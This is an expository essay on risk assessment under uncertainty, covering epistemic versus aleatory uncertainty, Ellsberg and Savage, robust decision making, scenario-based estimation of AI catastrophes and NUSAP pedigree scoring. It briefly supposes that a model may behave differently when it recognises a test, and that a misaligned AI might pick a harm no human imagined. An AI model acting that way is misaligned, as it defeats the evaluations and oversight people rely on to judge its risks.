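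Not everyone accepts that step. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* argues that the prominence of probability theory has blurred the difference between variability and lack of information. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) takes what it describes as the majority view, that probability can also represent ignorance, either as a degree of belief or because using it is practical.

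Li and colleagues' own updates also show that epistemic uncertainty can fall by one measure while the range of probabilities widens. In the load example, five pairs of measurements cut the spread of the failure probability, relative to its average, by 63%. Li and colleagues describe the intervals as narrower, which is true of the ratio between top and bottom. But the 95% interval went from roughly 0–16% to 0.4–24%, so the distance between its ends grew. In their second example, a building foundation, the interval moved from 0.7–16% to 11–55%. The measurements were informative, but mostly because they revealed a higher risk. An assessor who promises that a study will reduce uncertainty should make clear that this doesn't guarantee a smaller range, let alone a smaller risk.

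### Chance and ignorance in tests of AI models

Tests of AI models have an obvious source of chance. Language models usually generate text by picking each word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted set of candidates, so the same prompt can produce a working attack on one run and a useless one on the next. Users also differ in skill and patience, and they word their requests differently. An assessor concerned with a large population of users can treat this variation as aleatory too. (An assessor concerned with one particular criminal group can't, because that group's skill is a fact to find out, and attackers choose their prompts instead of drawing them at random.)

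Repeating runs on the same tasks averages out the randomness in a model's outputs but does not reduce other sources of error. Suppose evaluators give a model ten hacking tasks and it succeeds 30% of the time on average, but its true success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If they drew the tasks at random from all the tasks they care about, one run per task gives the average score a standard error of about 14 points. A hundred runs per task reduce this to about 9.5 points, and further runs hardly help because they use the same ten tasks. One run on each of 100 tasks drawn the same way gives a standard error of about 4.6 points with a tenth as many runs.

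Adding more tasks will not reduce uncertainty about factors that affect all of them. The evaluators may have given the model poor tools, or the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The test networks may be easier to break into than real networks that people are defending. Errors like these affect every run in the same direction, just as the unknown *p* affects all 20 attempts. If the tools are poor, more runs will give a more precise estimate of how the model performs with those tools, but will not show how it would perform with better ones.

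Repeated runs also don't remove chance variation. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes that more data may improve the estimate of a distribution, but the variability remains. If a model succeeds on 30% of runs, more runs make the evaluators surer of that figure, but the model still has a 30% chance of succeeding for the next criminal who uses it.

An average score of 30% could mean that the model solves every task on 30% of runs, or that it solves 30% of the tasks every time and the rest never. The difference matters a great deal for risk. A criminal who can try ten times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, would succeed on 97% of tasks in the first case and on 30% in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires running each task several times.

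Machine-learning researchers also use and argue about these two terms, though they usually write "aleatoric" instead of "aleatory". They commonly call uncertainty in a model's predictions epistemic if more training data would remove it, and aleatoric if it would remain even with unlimited data. One objection is that what remains depends on the information the model receives. A classifier that cannot tell whether a blurred shape is a dog might be able to with a sharper camera, and a chatbot can resolve an ambiguous question by asking the user what it means. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition handles this objection quite well because it depends only on what a particular modeller expects to be able to reduce. Risk assessors who borrow these terms could confuse a classifier's epistemic uncertainty about the things it classifies with their own epistemic uncertainty about the classifier.

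## Deciding when a probability cannot be supported

Most of the calculations for the hypothetical cyberattacks weight success rates of 1% and 10% equally. If the assessors can't defend that weighting, they can't defend the 53% chance of a successful attack next year either. Economists and statisticians have argued for a century about whether people are ever unable to defend any probability, and what they should do if they are. Vocabulary is part of the problem, because the several terms for lacking a probability cover different situations.

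### Unknown probabilities and unknown outcomes

The oldest of these names, Knightian uncertainty, comes from the American economist Knight (1921). In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, he reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is too unusual. Today, Knightian uncertainty generally means people can list the possible outcomes but cannot justify probabilities for them.

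Knight also conceded that people who face a single isolated case turn their opinion into a probability anyway, and that it then makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. He thought such cases were rare, because most people make many decisions of similar size over a lifetime, but he made an exception for decisions that put someone's whole fortune or life at stake. A catastrophe is closer to that exception than to fire insurance, so Knight gives less support to people who refuse to estimate catastrophic risks than his reputation suggests.

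Deep uncertainty is a broader idea than Knightian uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into that model, or the value of the outcomes. By this definition, two ministries that accept the same probabilities but disagree about how much lost privacy a prevented cyberattack is worth face deep uncertainty, but not Knightian uncertainty.

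Sometimes people cannot even list the possible outcomes. Kay and King's *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) counts this as radical uncertainty, along with anything else that people can neither look up nor describe with a known probability distribution, including vague questions and ordinary missing information. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to estimate the risks of frontier AI, borrows the term for the narrower case in which nobody has conceived of all the relevant events. Nuclear engineers use a similar concept called completeness uncertainty.

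How a developer can plan for a risk depends on whether only its probability is unknown or the outcome itself is. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that once a general-purpose AI model can write code, anyone can foresee that somebody will trick it into writing malware. They do not see how to attach a probability to this before the model is in wide use. The developer can still plan for malware, but not in the same way for a misuse that nobody has thought of.

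### The case for always giving a number

Many statisticians would say that the assessors have a probability but haven't looked for it. The argument goes back to Bruno de Finetti and L. J. Savage. In it, an assessor chooses between two bets with the same prize. One pays if the true success rate of the cyberattacks is 10%, and the other pays if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The assessor will choose the urn if every ball is red and the success rate if none is. Somewhere in between, the two bets will seem equally good, and the share of red balls at that point is the assessor's probability that the success rate is 10%.

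Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences obey seven conditions behaves as though they had a single probability for each event and maximised expected utility. If a person's betting odds break the rules of probability, an opponent can offer a set of bets that the person will accept but is certain to lose money on overall.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two imaginary urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. When people can win $100 by drawing a red ball, most prefer to draw from the urn with the known mix. When the prize is for drawing black instead, most still prefer the known mix. No probability fits both choices. The first implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and the second implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

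In a variation, a single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both bets in each pair pay the same on a yellow ball, so under Savage's conditions the yellow balls should not affect the choice.

Ellsberg put these choices to leading decision theorists and gave them time to think. Some changed their answers to fit the theory, while others, including Savage himself, saw the conflict and kept their preferences. Ellsberg argued that people who distrust their best estimate act as if the bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than that estimate implies, without actually expecting the worst.

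The statistician Howard Raiffa responded by proposing a fair coin toss to choose the bet on the three-colour urn. Under plan A, heads means betting on red and tails means betting on "black or yellow". Under plan B, heads means betting on black and tails means betting on "red or yellow". Someone with the common preferences prefers plan A however the coin lands, but both plans win exactly half the time, whatever is in the urn. Ellsberg thought that adding the coin changed the choice. Raiffa's argument is also harder to apply to catastrophic risk. The coin removes the effect of the unknown proportion only because both sides of the bet are on offer, and an organisation that stands to lose from cyberattacks usually holds just one side.

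Savage admitted that his theory could not separate the probabilities people feel sure of from those they don't. An assessor can express that difference by replacing the single probability with a set of probabilities. For example, they might put the chance of the 10% case between 10% and 60%. They would then bet on it if the odds implied a chance below 10%, bet against it if the odds implied a chance above 60%, and decline any bet in between. Ellsberg showed in his doctoral thesis that people can hold such ranges without exposing themselves to a guaranteed loss.

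A range of probabilities does not by itself determine which option to choose. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for choosing, known as maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected result under every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. The rule accounts for the common choices in Ellsberg's experiments. It is also very sensitive to which probabilities are included, because only the least favourable one for each option affects the answer. An assessor who widens the range to be safe therefore also makes the decision more cautious, possibly without meaning to.

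Kay and King reject the Bayesian position more completely, arguing that attaching subjective probabilities to all possible events leads to spurious precision. They say that before COVID-19, people knew pandemics were likely but did not know enough to give a probability to a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. This example is weaker than it looks, because anyone deciding in 2018 how many masks to store needed the chance of any serious respiratory pandemic in the next couple of decades, rather than of that particular event. The influenza pandemics of the twentieth century gave them some basis for estimating that broader chance.

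An assessor can always produce a probability by thinking about bets, but it may not be consistent with the one they give when asked about the opposite bet. Whether this matters depends on the decision.

### Buying a safeguard without knowing the odds

Suppose attackers attempt 20 cyberattacks a year, each success costs 10 units of money, and a safeguard that halves the number of successes costs 3 units a year. At a success rate of 1%, the average yearly loss is 2 units without the safeguard and 4 with it (3 for the safeguard and 1 for attacks). At 10%, the loss is 20 units without the safeguard and 13 with it.

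Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options without using probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best option in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Option | Loss at 1% | Loss at 10% | Regret at 1% | Regret at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2 | 20 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
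| Safeguard | 4 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Minimax regret favours buying the safeguard. The method uses no explicit probabilities, and with two options, each best in one of two cases, it always gives the same answer as treating the cases as equally likely. By using it, the assessors who refused to call 1% and 10% "equally credible" would have acted as though they were. The choice would also stay the same if a good study made the 10% case very unlikely without ruling it out, because the table would not change.

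Now let *q* be the decision-maker's credence in the 10% case, meaning how probable they consider it. The expected loss is 2 + 18*q* without the safeguard and 4 + 9*q* with it. The safeguard is the better choice whenever

2 + 18*q* > 4 + 9*q*, or *q* > 2/9

The safeguard is justified if *q* is above 2/9, or about 22%. One assessor might put *q* at 30% and another at 80%, but both should want the safeguard. The assessors may only need to record that every credence they are willing to defend is above 2/9.

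It is also easier to learn which side of a threshold an assessor's probability falls on than to learn its exact value. One way is to offer the assessor a choice between betting on the 10% case and betting on drawing a red ball from an urn with two red balls and seven white ones. An assessor who prefers the 10% case should want the safeguard. Ellsberg's results suggest also offering the opposite bet, a choice between the 1% case and a white ball. An assessor who prefers the 1% case should decline the safeguard. If the assessor prefers the urn both times, their range of credences includes 2/9, and the record should say so.

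In that situation the choice of rule starts to matter. With a range from 10% to 60%, the expected loss is between 3.8 and 12.8 without the safeguard and between 4.9 and 9.4 with it. A follower of Gilboa and Schmeidler compares the highest expected losses, 12.8 and 9.4, and buys the safeguard, whereas someone who trusts the bottom of the range compares 3.8 with 4.9 and doesn't.

Ellsberg's own rule falls between these, giving some weight to the expected loss under the best estimate and the rest to the worst case. Suppose the best estimate of *q* is 10%, but the assessors cannot exclude any value. A decision-maker should then buy the safeguard only if they give that estimate a weight below about 86%. The assessors' confidence in the estimate can therefore reverse the decision even when the estimate stays the same, which is a good reason to record confidence separately.

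The threshold applies only to this decision. If the safeguard cost 8 units, *q* would have to exceed 7/9, and the two assessors at 30% and 80% would disagree about buying it. A reader considering a different safeguard may need more than "above 2/9", so the assessors should also record their range of credences.

### Testing a plan in many futures

Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for real decisions, which have more than two cases and more than one doubtful number. They look for strategies that do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and under the values of the different parties. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or even millions of times with different assumptions, look for the conditions under which a plan fails, change the plan, and test it again. In *Supporting Climate-Related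 Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) still presents the method as a way to improve decisions rather than predictions.

In an early application in 2000, Robalino and Lempert compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technology, both, and neither. They chose 1,611 combinations of values for 30 uncertain inputs. Every combination reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their implied emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Combining the tax with the subsidy was robust both by minimax regret and by the number of futures in which it did well.

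For the cyberattacks, the analysts would vary the number of attempts, the success rate and the share of attacks that the safeguard stops. The safeguard is worth its 3 units if it prevents more than 0.3 successful attacks a year. With 20 attempts a year, the success rate has to be above 3% if the safeguard stops half of the attacks, and above 7.5% if it stops a fifth. The safeguard's effectiveness matters as much as the criminals' success rate, and the assessors can test a safeguard far more easily than they can survey criminals.

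Robust strategies are often adaptive, meaning that people change them as they learn. In Lempert and colleagues' sustainable-development example, no fixed strategy was robust. The organisation in the cyberattack example could buy the safeguard now and drop it if two years pass without a successful attack. If the success rate is 1%, it has an 82% chance of correctly dropping the safeguard. If the rate is 10%, it has a 13% chance of dropping it by mistake. The organisation can calculate these figures and decide whether they are acceptable without having a credence in either rate.

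The method still relies on judgements about likelihood, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Analysts who test success rates from 1% to 10% have decided that 40% is too unlikely to test. Counting the futures in which a plan does well also gives each future the same weight, much as minimax regret did with the two cases. The method is useful because it moves the argument from exact probabilities to the conditions under which a plan fails.

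### Scenarios that nobody has listed

All of these rules start from a list of outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues think that for frontier AI, the main problem is making that list. They compare AI with a new medicine. Regulators may not know how likely a drug is to damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how harmful it is. Some harms from AI are ones nobody has thought of, and people can't assign a probability to an event they can't describe.

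Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those known to God alone. They propose to keep moving events from the last group into the imagined one and to estimate each as it arrives. Under this proposal, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is in a given period and how much damage it would do. The underwriters also revise their estimates for events that have happened. The agency combines the figures, publishes them with the story, and starts on another story.

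This follows an existing exercise in terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack has happened. In an AI version by Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist makes a nerve agent with an AI model's help and leaves it in New York subway cars that 5,000 people then use.

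Each kind of catastrophe adds its expected number per year, multiplied by its average damage, to the total expected loss. Suppose the cyberattack assessors left out AI-assisted sabotage by employees, which the underwriters expect once in 20 years, causing 40 units of damage. That adds 2 units a year, as much as all the criminals' attacks at the 1% success rate. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of the scenario unaided would understate the loss by an average of 1.5 units a year.

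Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version of this, but the proof assumes much of what a sceptic would question. They measure the unaided analyst's error against their own process's estimate rather than the true risk. They also assume that the underwriters' errors in estimating damage average out to zero. If underwriters consistently misjudge AI catastrophes, adding more scenarios will not correct the error.

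The terrorism exercise doesn't settle that doubt, because insurers mainly estimate losses in it. They know what buildings and medical treatment cost, so they can estimate the losses from a kind of bomb that has never gone off. Estimating how often someone will set one off is a different skill, and Knight would have called that frequency unmeasurable. Details such as the street corner and wind direction help an insurer estimate the damage, but each one makes the exact scenario less likely. Underwriters would therefore have to estimate the frequency of a whole class of attacks, such as radioactive bombs in American cities, and use the details only to estimate damage.

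The proposal is probably most useful in that it separates the writers from the underwriters. A vivid story can make a catastrophe seem likelier than it is, and an independent group can counter this by assigning it a very low frequency. This works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if the story alarms the underwriters too, their inflated estimate could trigger an unjustified ban or delay that an analyst who never imagined the scenario would have avoided. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when one bad estimate affects the average most.

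Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Writers tend to imagine things similar to what they already know. Criminals can read published scenarios, and a misaligned AI system might choose a harmful action precisely because no human had imagined it, so some scenarios may have to stay private. The estimate leaves out whatever nobody imagines, and people who have worked through a long list may underrate what is missing. Carpenter and colleagues have not yet tried the procedure on AI, and they say that running it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

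### When to call an uncertainty "deep"

Assessors need a way to distinguish a probability they cannot support from one they would rather not give. Knight's definition suggests starting with the group of instances. There may be no records of attacks that used this AI model, but there are records of attacks that used earlier tools, and these may support an answer to a wider question. If the assessors think the older attacks are a poor guide, they should write down why. If their reason is that the new model is different, they should name the step of the threat model that it changes.

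Assessors should apply the label "deep uncertainty" to as little of an assessment as possible. An assessment may have one link that nobody can estimate and five that people can. Zanotti and colleagues divide risk into the source of harm, the people and assets exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. A hospital that cannot estimate how often criminals will attack it can still assess its vulnerability by finding out how long it would take to restore its records. Assessors can use the definition by Lempert and colleagues to specify whether they lack a model, a probability or an agreed value. More evidence on attack rates will not settle a dispute about values.

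Even very uncertain assessors can almost always rule out some values. Those who say that the attackers' success rate is deeply uncertain would probably still bet heavily that it isn't above 90%. They can report that as a probability bound, and if they know the safeguard's threshold, they may find that a rough bound is enough for the decision. EFSA has its own rule for results that remain inconclusive after such efforts. Some researchers now build numerical models of AI risk from expert judgement, so assessors who claim that a quantity cannot be estimated should explain where those attempts go wrong.

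A "no probability" label can also go out of date. Zanotti and colleagues were writing about the time before a model's large-scale release. Once millions of people are using the model, the developer can count attempts at misuse, and the label may no longer be accurate. Assessors should therefore date the label and state what observation would justify removing it.

The danger of claiming "deep uncertainty" is that it lets forecasters avoid giving a forecast that could be shown to be wrong. People still have to make a decision, and that decision usually implies something about the probability. An organisation that tries to minimise its expected losses and declines the 3-unit safeguard is acting as though the chance of the 10% case is below 2/9. If its assessors have called that chance unknowable, someone should ask whether they accept the figure that the decision implies. The same applies to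 a regulator who bans a model because of one terrible scenario.

Assessors who call every difficult question deeply uncertain and refuse to estimate also never learn how reliable their judgement is. Knight observed that even when events are too unusual to group together, people can group one person's judgements, whose errors tend to cancel out to some degree. An assessor who gives probabilities for a hundred unusual events can later compare them with what happened. The comparison won't validate any single estimate, but it will show whether events the assessor called 10% likely happened about a tenth of the time.

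## Rating the knowledge behind an estimate with NUSAP

A forecaster's track record takes years to build, and even a good one doesn't show whether a particular estimate deserves trust. Readers can judge an estimate sooner if they know how someone arrived at it. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed a notation that keeps this information next to the number. Its name, NUSAP, comes from its five fields: Numeral, Unit, Spread, Assessment and Pedigree. *The NUSAP Categories* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1990) sets out the first three fields, which are familiar to most scientists, unlike the last two.

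NUSAP rates the knowledge behind an estimate because a precise figure can rest on poor knowledge. Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, give the example of a marksman with a faulty sight, whose shots land close together but all miss. Someone who saw the holes but not the target would think this was excellent shooting. Scientists are usually in that position, because they can measure how much their readings scatter but cannot see the true value. To judge whether the readings are near it, they have to rely on experience with the method. A wide range can also rest on very good knowledge.

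Costanza and colleagues illustrate the problem with a study of wetlands in Louisiana. The study valued the shrimp at $10.85 per acre per year and all the benefits it could price at $168.78. That total is given to the cent, but a second method, which started from the solar energy that the wetland captures, gave between $509 and $847, or three to five times as much.

### The five fields

Suppose the assessors in the cyberattack example think the true number of attempts could be from 10 to 30 a year. They could fill in the fields as follows.

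- **Numeral:** 20. The number should have no more digits than the spread justifies. It can also be looser than an ordinary number. As PBL's *Goals and use*, a guide from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, points out, "a million" does not usually mean the whole number just after 999,999.
- **Unit:** attempts a year, under the assessors' own definition of an attempt. Units can include a date, which matters for money.
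- **Spread:** ±50%. When a range is very wide, a factor is clearer than a percentage. The success probability, which is either 1% or 10%, has a spread of "factor of 10".
- **Assessment:** "probably too low, because some victims do not report". This field holds a judgement about reliability. It could also be a significance level, a word such as "optimistic", or an estimate of systematic error, which PBL warns that people can make well only in retrospect.
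- **Pedigree:** a set of scores for how people produced the number.

PBL's *Sorts and locations of uncertainty addressed* links Spread to inexactness, Assessment to unreliability, and Pedigree to the border with ignorance. The last two overlap in practice. Costanza and colleagues calculate the assessment directly from the pedigree, as a grade between 0 and 1. They apply this to a forecast by the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, that the planet would warm by 1.6 to 4.5 °C over 40 years. In their notation it becomes

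3 °C ±50% [0.5]

The 0.5 summarises three scores, each out of 4, for the quality of the theory, the quality of the data, and how widely other scientists accept the result. Costanza and colleagues gave the forecast a 2 on each, because it relied on computational models and calculated data, and its acceptance seemed to be medium. The total is 6 out of a possible 12, or 0.5.

### The pedigree matrix

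A pedigree matrix describes each score level in words so that a 2 means the same thing to every rater. Different kinds of information need different criteria, and analysts have drafted many versions. The matrix below has become a common starting point for rating a single number. Risbey and others developed it for data on pollutant emissions, and PBL reproduces it.

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Methodological rigour | Validation |
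|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Measures exactly the quantity wanted | Controlled experiments; large samples, measured directly | Best available practice in a well-established discipline | Checked against independent measurements of the same quantity over a long domain |
| 3 | Good fit to the quantity wanted | Historical or field data; uncontrolled experiments; small direct samples | Reliable and common method in an established discipline, or best practice in an immature one | Checked against independent measurements of a closely related quantity over a shorter period |
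| 2 | Well correlated, but a different thing | Modelled or derived data; indirect measurements | Acceptable method, with limited agreement on its reliability | Checked against measurements that are not independent, or a proxy, or over a limited domain |
| 1 | Weakly correlated, with something in common | Educated guesses; rules of thumb | Preliminary method of unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect check |
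| 0 | Not correlated or clearly related | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | No check |

The proxy criterion is how close the measured quantity is to the one the assessment needs. Empirical basis is how directly the number comes from observation. The third criterion is how closely the method matches what specialists in the field would accept, and the fourth is whether anyone has checked the result against other data.

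The two inputs of the cyberattack example might score like this, with invented evidence behind them.

| Criterion | Number of attempts | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 3: reported incidents in which investigators found signs of AI use | 2: attacks that used earlier tools |
| Empirical basis | 3: a small set of field records | 1: educated guesses by two security consultants |
| Methodological rigour | 2: a usual way of tracing attackers' tools, though investigators disagree about how well it works | 2: a usual questionnaire, with similar disagreement |
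| Validation | 1: a rough comparison with victims whom criminals name online | 0: none |
| Total | 9 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

These scores let a reader challenge specific judgments that a bare "10%" doesn't show. Someone who thinks attacks with earlier tools are a poor guide to attacks with the new model can argue that the proxy score should be 1, and the assessors then have to defend their 2.

Costanza and colleagues also propose rules for carrying spreads and grades through a calculation. When two numbers are multiplied, their proportional spreads build up, and the product takes the lower of the two grades. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the success probability, so it ranges from 0.1 (10 attempts at 1%) to 3 (30 attempts at 10%), a factor of 30. Its grade is 5/16, or about 0.3. Better incident records would improve the estimate of attempts but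 would not change the product's grade, which comes from the success probability.

### Finding the weak links

*Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment* (Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues, 2005) reviews four case studies of differing complexity and concludes that NUSAP works on complex models as well as simple calculations, and on assumptions as well as single numbers. It also recommends a diagnostic diagram for deciding which inputs to worry about, since an assessment may have dozens and nobody has time to improve them all.

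The diagram plots each input by its influence on the result and its pedigree strength. Analysts can measure influence as, for example, the input's share of the variance in a Monte Carlo simulation. Pedigree strength is the sum of the input's scores divided by the highest possible sum. Inputs with a lot of influence and a weak pedigree are the first candidates for more research, while those with a weak pedigree but hardly any influence can wait.

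In the cyberattack example, if 10 and 30 attempts are equally likely and independent of the success probability, the success probability accounts for 62% of the variance in the expected number of successes. The number of attempts accounts for 23%, and the interaction between the two accounts for the remaining 15%. The success probability also has the weaker pedigree, so the assessors should spend their research budget on improving that estimate.

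The diagram is, however, least reliable for the inputs it is meant to identify. An input's influence depends on the spread that the assessors gave it, and if they know little about the input, they may also know little about its spread. Suppose the two consultants had confidently guessed a success probability of 5% to 6%. If those two values were equally likely, the input's share of the variance would fall to about 3%, and the diagram would place it among the harmless inputs, although the evidence would be just as poor as before. Assessors can guard against this by widening the spread of every low-scoring input before they calculate its influence, and checking which ones change position on the diagram.

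Scoring usually involves several experts. PBL shows an example from TIMER, a model of energy use, in which six experts rated a parameter for the depletion of natural gas. The results appear as a kite diagram, a four-cornered shape with one criterion on each axis, 0 at the centre and 4 at the corners. The area within the lowest scores on each axis is green, the band between the lowest and highest scores is amber, and everything beyond is red. A broad amber band means that the experts disagreed. If one expert's low score greatly shrinks the green area, a lighter green shows how far the area would extend without that score.

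### Rating assumptions: salmonella in Belgian pork

Proxy and validation are awkward criteria for an assumption, such as "defenders do not adapt during the year", which nobody measured in the first place. Dutch researchers therefore developed a separate matrix for assumptions. It treats an assumption as a choice and asks how much that choice depended on who made it. Boone (2011), in *Quality Assurance in Quantitative Microbial Risk Assessment*, used a version with these criteria:

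| Criterion | Score 0 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of situational limitations | With more time, money or data, the analysts would have assumed something completely different | Limitations hardly affected the choice |
| Plausibility | Fictional or speculative | Very plausible, with established theory behind it |
| Choice space | Many alternatives | Hardly any alternative |
| Agreement among peers | Hardly any expert would have assumed the same | At least 90% would have |

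A fifth column, for influence on the results, does not count towards the pedigree. It supplies the other axis of the diagnostic diagram when a proper sensitivity analysis is missing. Having more alternatives lowers the choice-space score, because if analysts could reasonably have assumed ten different things, their choice of one depends more on the analysts themselves.

In 2010, Boone, Van der Stede and their co-workers published an exercise that examined the assumptions in a model they were building of how many Belgians catch salmonella from minced pork. The model followed the meat from the farm to the kitchen. The team listed 39 assumptions, three experts picked the ten most important, and the modellers later added three more. Nine experts then discussed all 13 in a two-hour workshop and scored each one after the discussion.

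The weakest assumption concerned the number of bacteria on a carcass at the start of the slaughter line. The team had taken it from a British model, which put the figure at 10,000 bacteria per tenth of a square metre in 70% of cases and 10 million in the rest. The experts gave the assumption an average of 0.6 for plausibility and 1.1 overall, and they thought it had a very strong influence on the results. The assumption that thorough cooking kills salmonella scored 3.9 for plausibility.

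Partly because of the scores, the team replaced the British bacteria counts with data from Belgian slaughterhouses and kept only four of the 13 assumptions in the final model. The team had already found problems when it rated the model's data. Boone thinks it helped to run the workshop while the model was still being built, unlike earlier exercises that rated finished models. Nobody tested whether the new model predicted illness better, but the exercise was still useful because it helped persuade the team to discard a bad number.

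### Turning scores into spread

Life-cycle assessors, who add up a product's environmental effects from raw material to waste, adapted the pedigree matrix for their own use. Weidema and Wesnæs (1996), in *Data quality management for life cycle inventories*, introduced it to the field with a study of the energy that goes into a kilogram of rye bread. Amini Toosi (2026), in *Pedigree matrix*, lists their five indicators: the data's reliability, their completeness, and how well they match the time, the place and the technology studied. Scores in this version run from 1 (best) to 5.

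The ecoinvent database, which supplies data for such studies, converts these scores into numbers that a simulation can use. Each score corresponds to an uncertainty factor. Another factor, *B*, depends on the type of material or emission. The database combines them as

*S* = exp √[(ln *U*₁)² + … + (ln *U*₅)² + (ln *B*)²]

where *U*₁ to *U*₅ are the factors for the five indicators. About 95% of the resulting distribution lies between the estimate divided by *S* and the estimate multiplied by *S*. Say that *B* is 1.05, two indicators have factors of 1.5 and 1.2, and the other three have a factor of 1, which adds nothing. Then *S* is 1.56, and an estimate of 100 kilowatt-hours gets a range from 64 to 156. The 1.5 does nearly all the work.

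The advantage is that weak evidence automatically produces a wider range, which then carries through to the final answer. However, the formula works only for quantities that follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that never goes below zero. The factors also came from expert judgement, as Ciroth (2012) reports in *Refining the pedigree matrix approach in ecoinvent*; they never exceed 2 and are mostly below 1.5. Ciroth's project aimed to replace them with factors derived from data such as industrial emissions and transport statistics. That is feasible for lorries and power stations because so many have been measured, but there are no comparable data on AI-assisted catastrophes.

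A deeper problem with the conversion is that it widens the range without shifting it. If the marksman's sight is bent to the left, the circle around the holes should move to the right, but a wider range only makes the circle bigger, and no score in the matrix gives the direction. Similarly, if the consultants' clients are unusually well defended, the guess about cyberattacks is too low, and widening the range around it does not help much. The Assessment field can record a suspected direction of error, but ecoinvent's formula cannot account for it. EFSA's guidance takes a position in the wider dispute over whether evidence quality belongs inside a probability at all.

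### The trouble with averages

Most users of NUSAP reduce a pedigree to a single number at some point. An input that scores 4 and 0 on two criteria has the same average, 2, as an input that scores 2 and 2, so the diagnostic diagram would give both the same strength.

But the matrix only puts the levels in order. Level 3 is better than level 2, which is better than level 1, but no one has shown that the steps between them are equal. Any other labels in the same order would record the raters' judgements just as accurately.

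| Labels for levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average for (4, 0) | Average for (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 5 | 8 |

The second row would suit someone who thinks a controlled experiment is worth far more than anything below it, and the third would suit someone who thinks most of the value comes from getting beyond pure speculation. Both views are reasonable, but they rank the two inputs in opposite orders. The inputs tied in the first row only because of an arbitrary choice of labels.

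Some comparisons hold under any relabelling. In the cyberattack example, the number of attempts scores at least as high as the success probability on every criterion, so it always ranks higher. But the size of the gap depends on the labels. With those in the last row, 9 against 5 becomes 31 against 21. An assessor may therefore say that the knowledge behind the number of attempts is better, but not that it is nearly twice as good.

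Using the lowest score instead of the average would avoid dependence on the spacing between scores, but it would rate an input with scores of 4, 4, 4 and 0 the same as one that scored 0 throughout. Printing all four scores is safest. It takes hardly more room than printing an average and lets readers see what to fix.

Costanza and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They describe the average as "a simple and suggestive index, and not a measured quantity", and consider it useful as long as nobody uses it in elaborate mathematics. That is a fair defence of a rough summary, but it fits less well with the rest of their paper, which takes weighted averages of grades and raises or lowers them by percentages. They say that users can change the details of the rules if the results seem too harsh, and that having some standard procedure matters more than those details.

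One of those rules is worth borrowing as a warning. When two nearly equal numbers are subtracted, the uncertainty in the difference can swamp it, so Costanza and colleagues reduce the grade by up to half. Uplift is exactly this kind of difference. If 34% of people succeed at a task with an AI model and 30% succeed without it, and each figure could be off by 5 points, then the uplift is 4 points, give or take 10. Two respectable measurements have produced an almost worthless one. (The halving itself is arbitrary, as Costanza and colleagues more or less admit.)

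More complicated summaries hide more information. Before the assumptions workshop, Boone's team had rated 101 candidate inputs for the pork model, using a matrix much like the one for emissions. They calculated each input's strength by multiplying the average score by a measure of the experts' agreement and by the share of experts who gave a score. If five of the ten experts left a criterion blank, its strength could not exceed 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, even if the other five gave it a 4. The experts left 51% of the validation scores blank. Overall strengths ranged from 0.04 to 0.39, but a reader cannot tell from such a figure whether the data were poor, the experts disagreed, or they didn't know enough to answer.

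Even kite diagrams, which PBL recommends partly because they avoid averaging the experts' opinions, can mislead. Boone notes that the areas depend on the order of the criteria around the diagram. If an input scores 4, 4, 0 and 0, the shape covers a quarter of the diagram when the two 4s are on neighbouring axes, but is a line with no area when they are on opposite axes.

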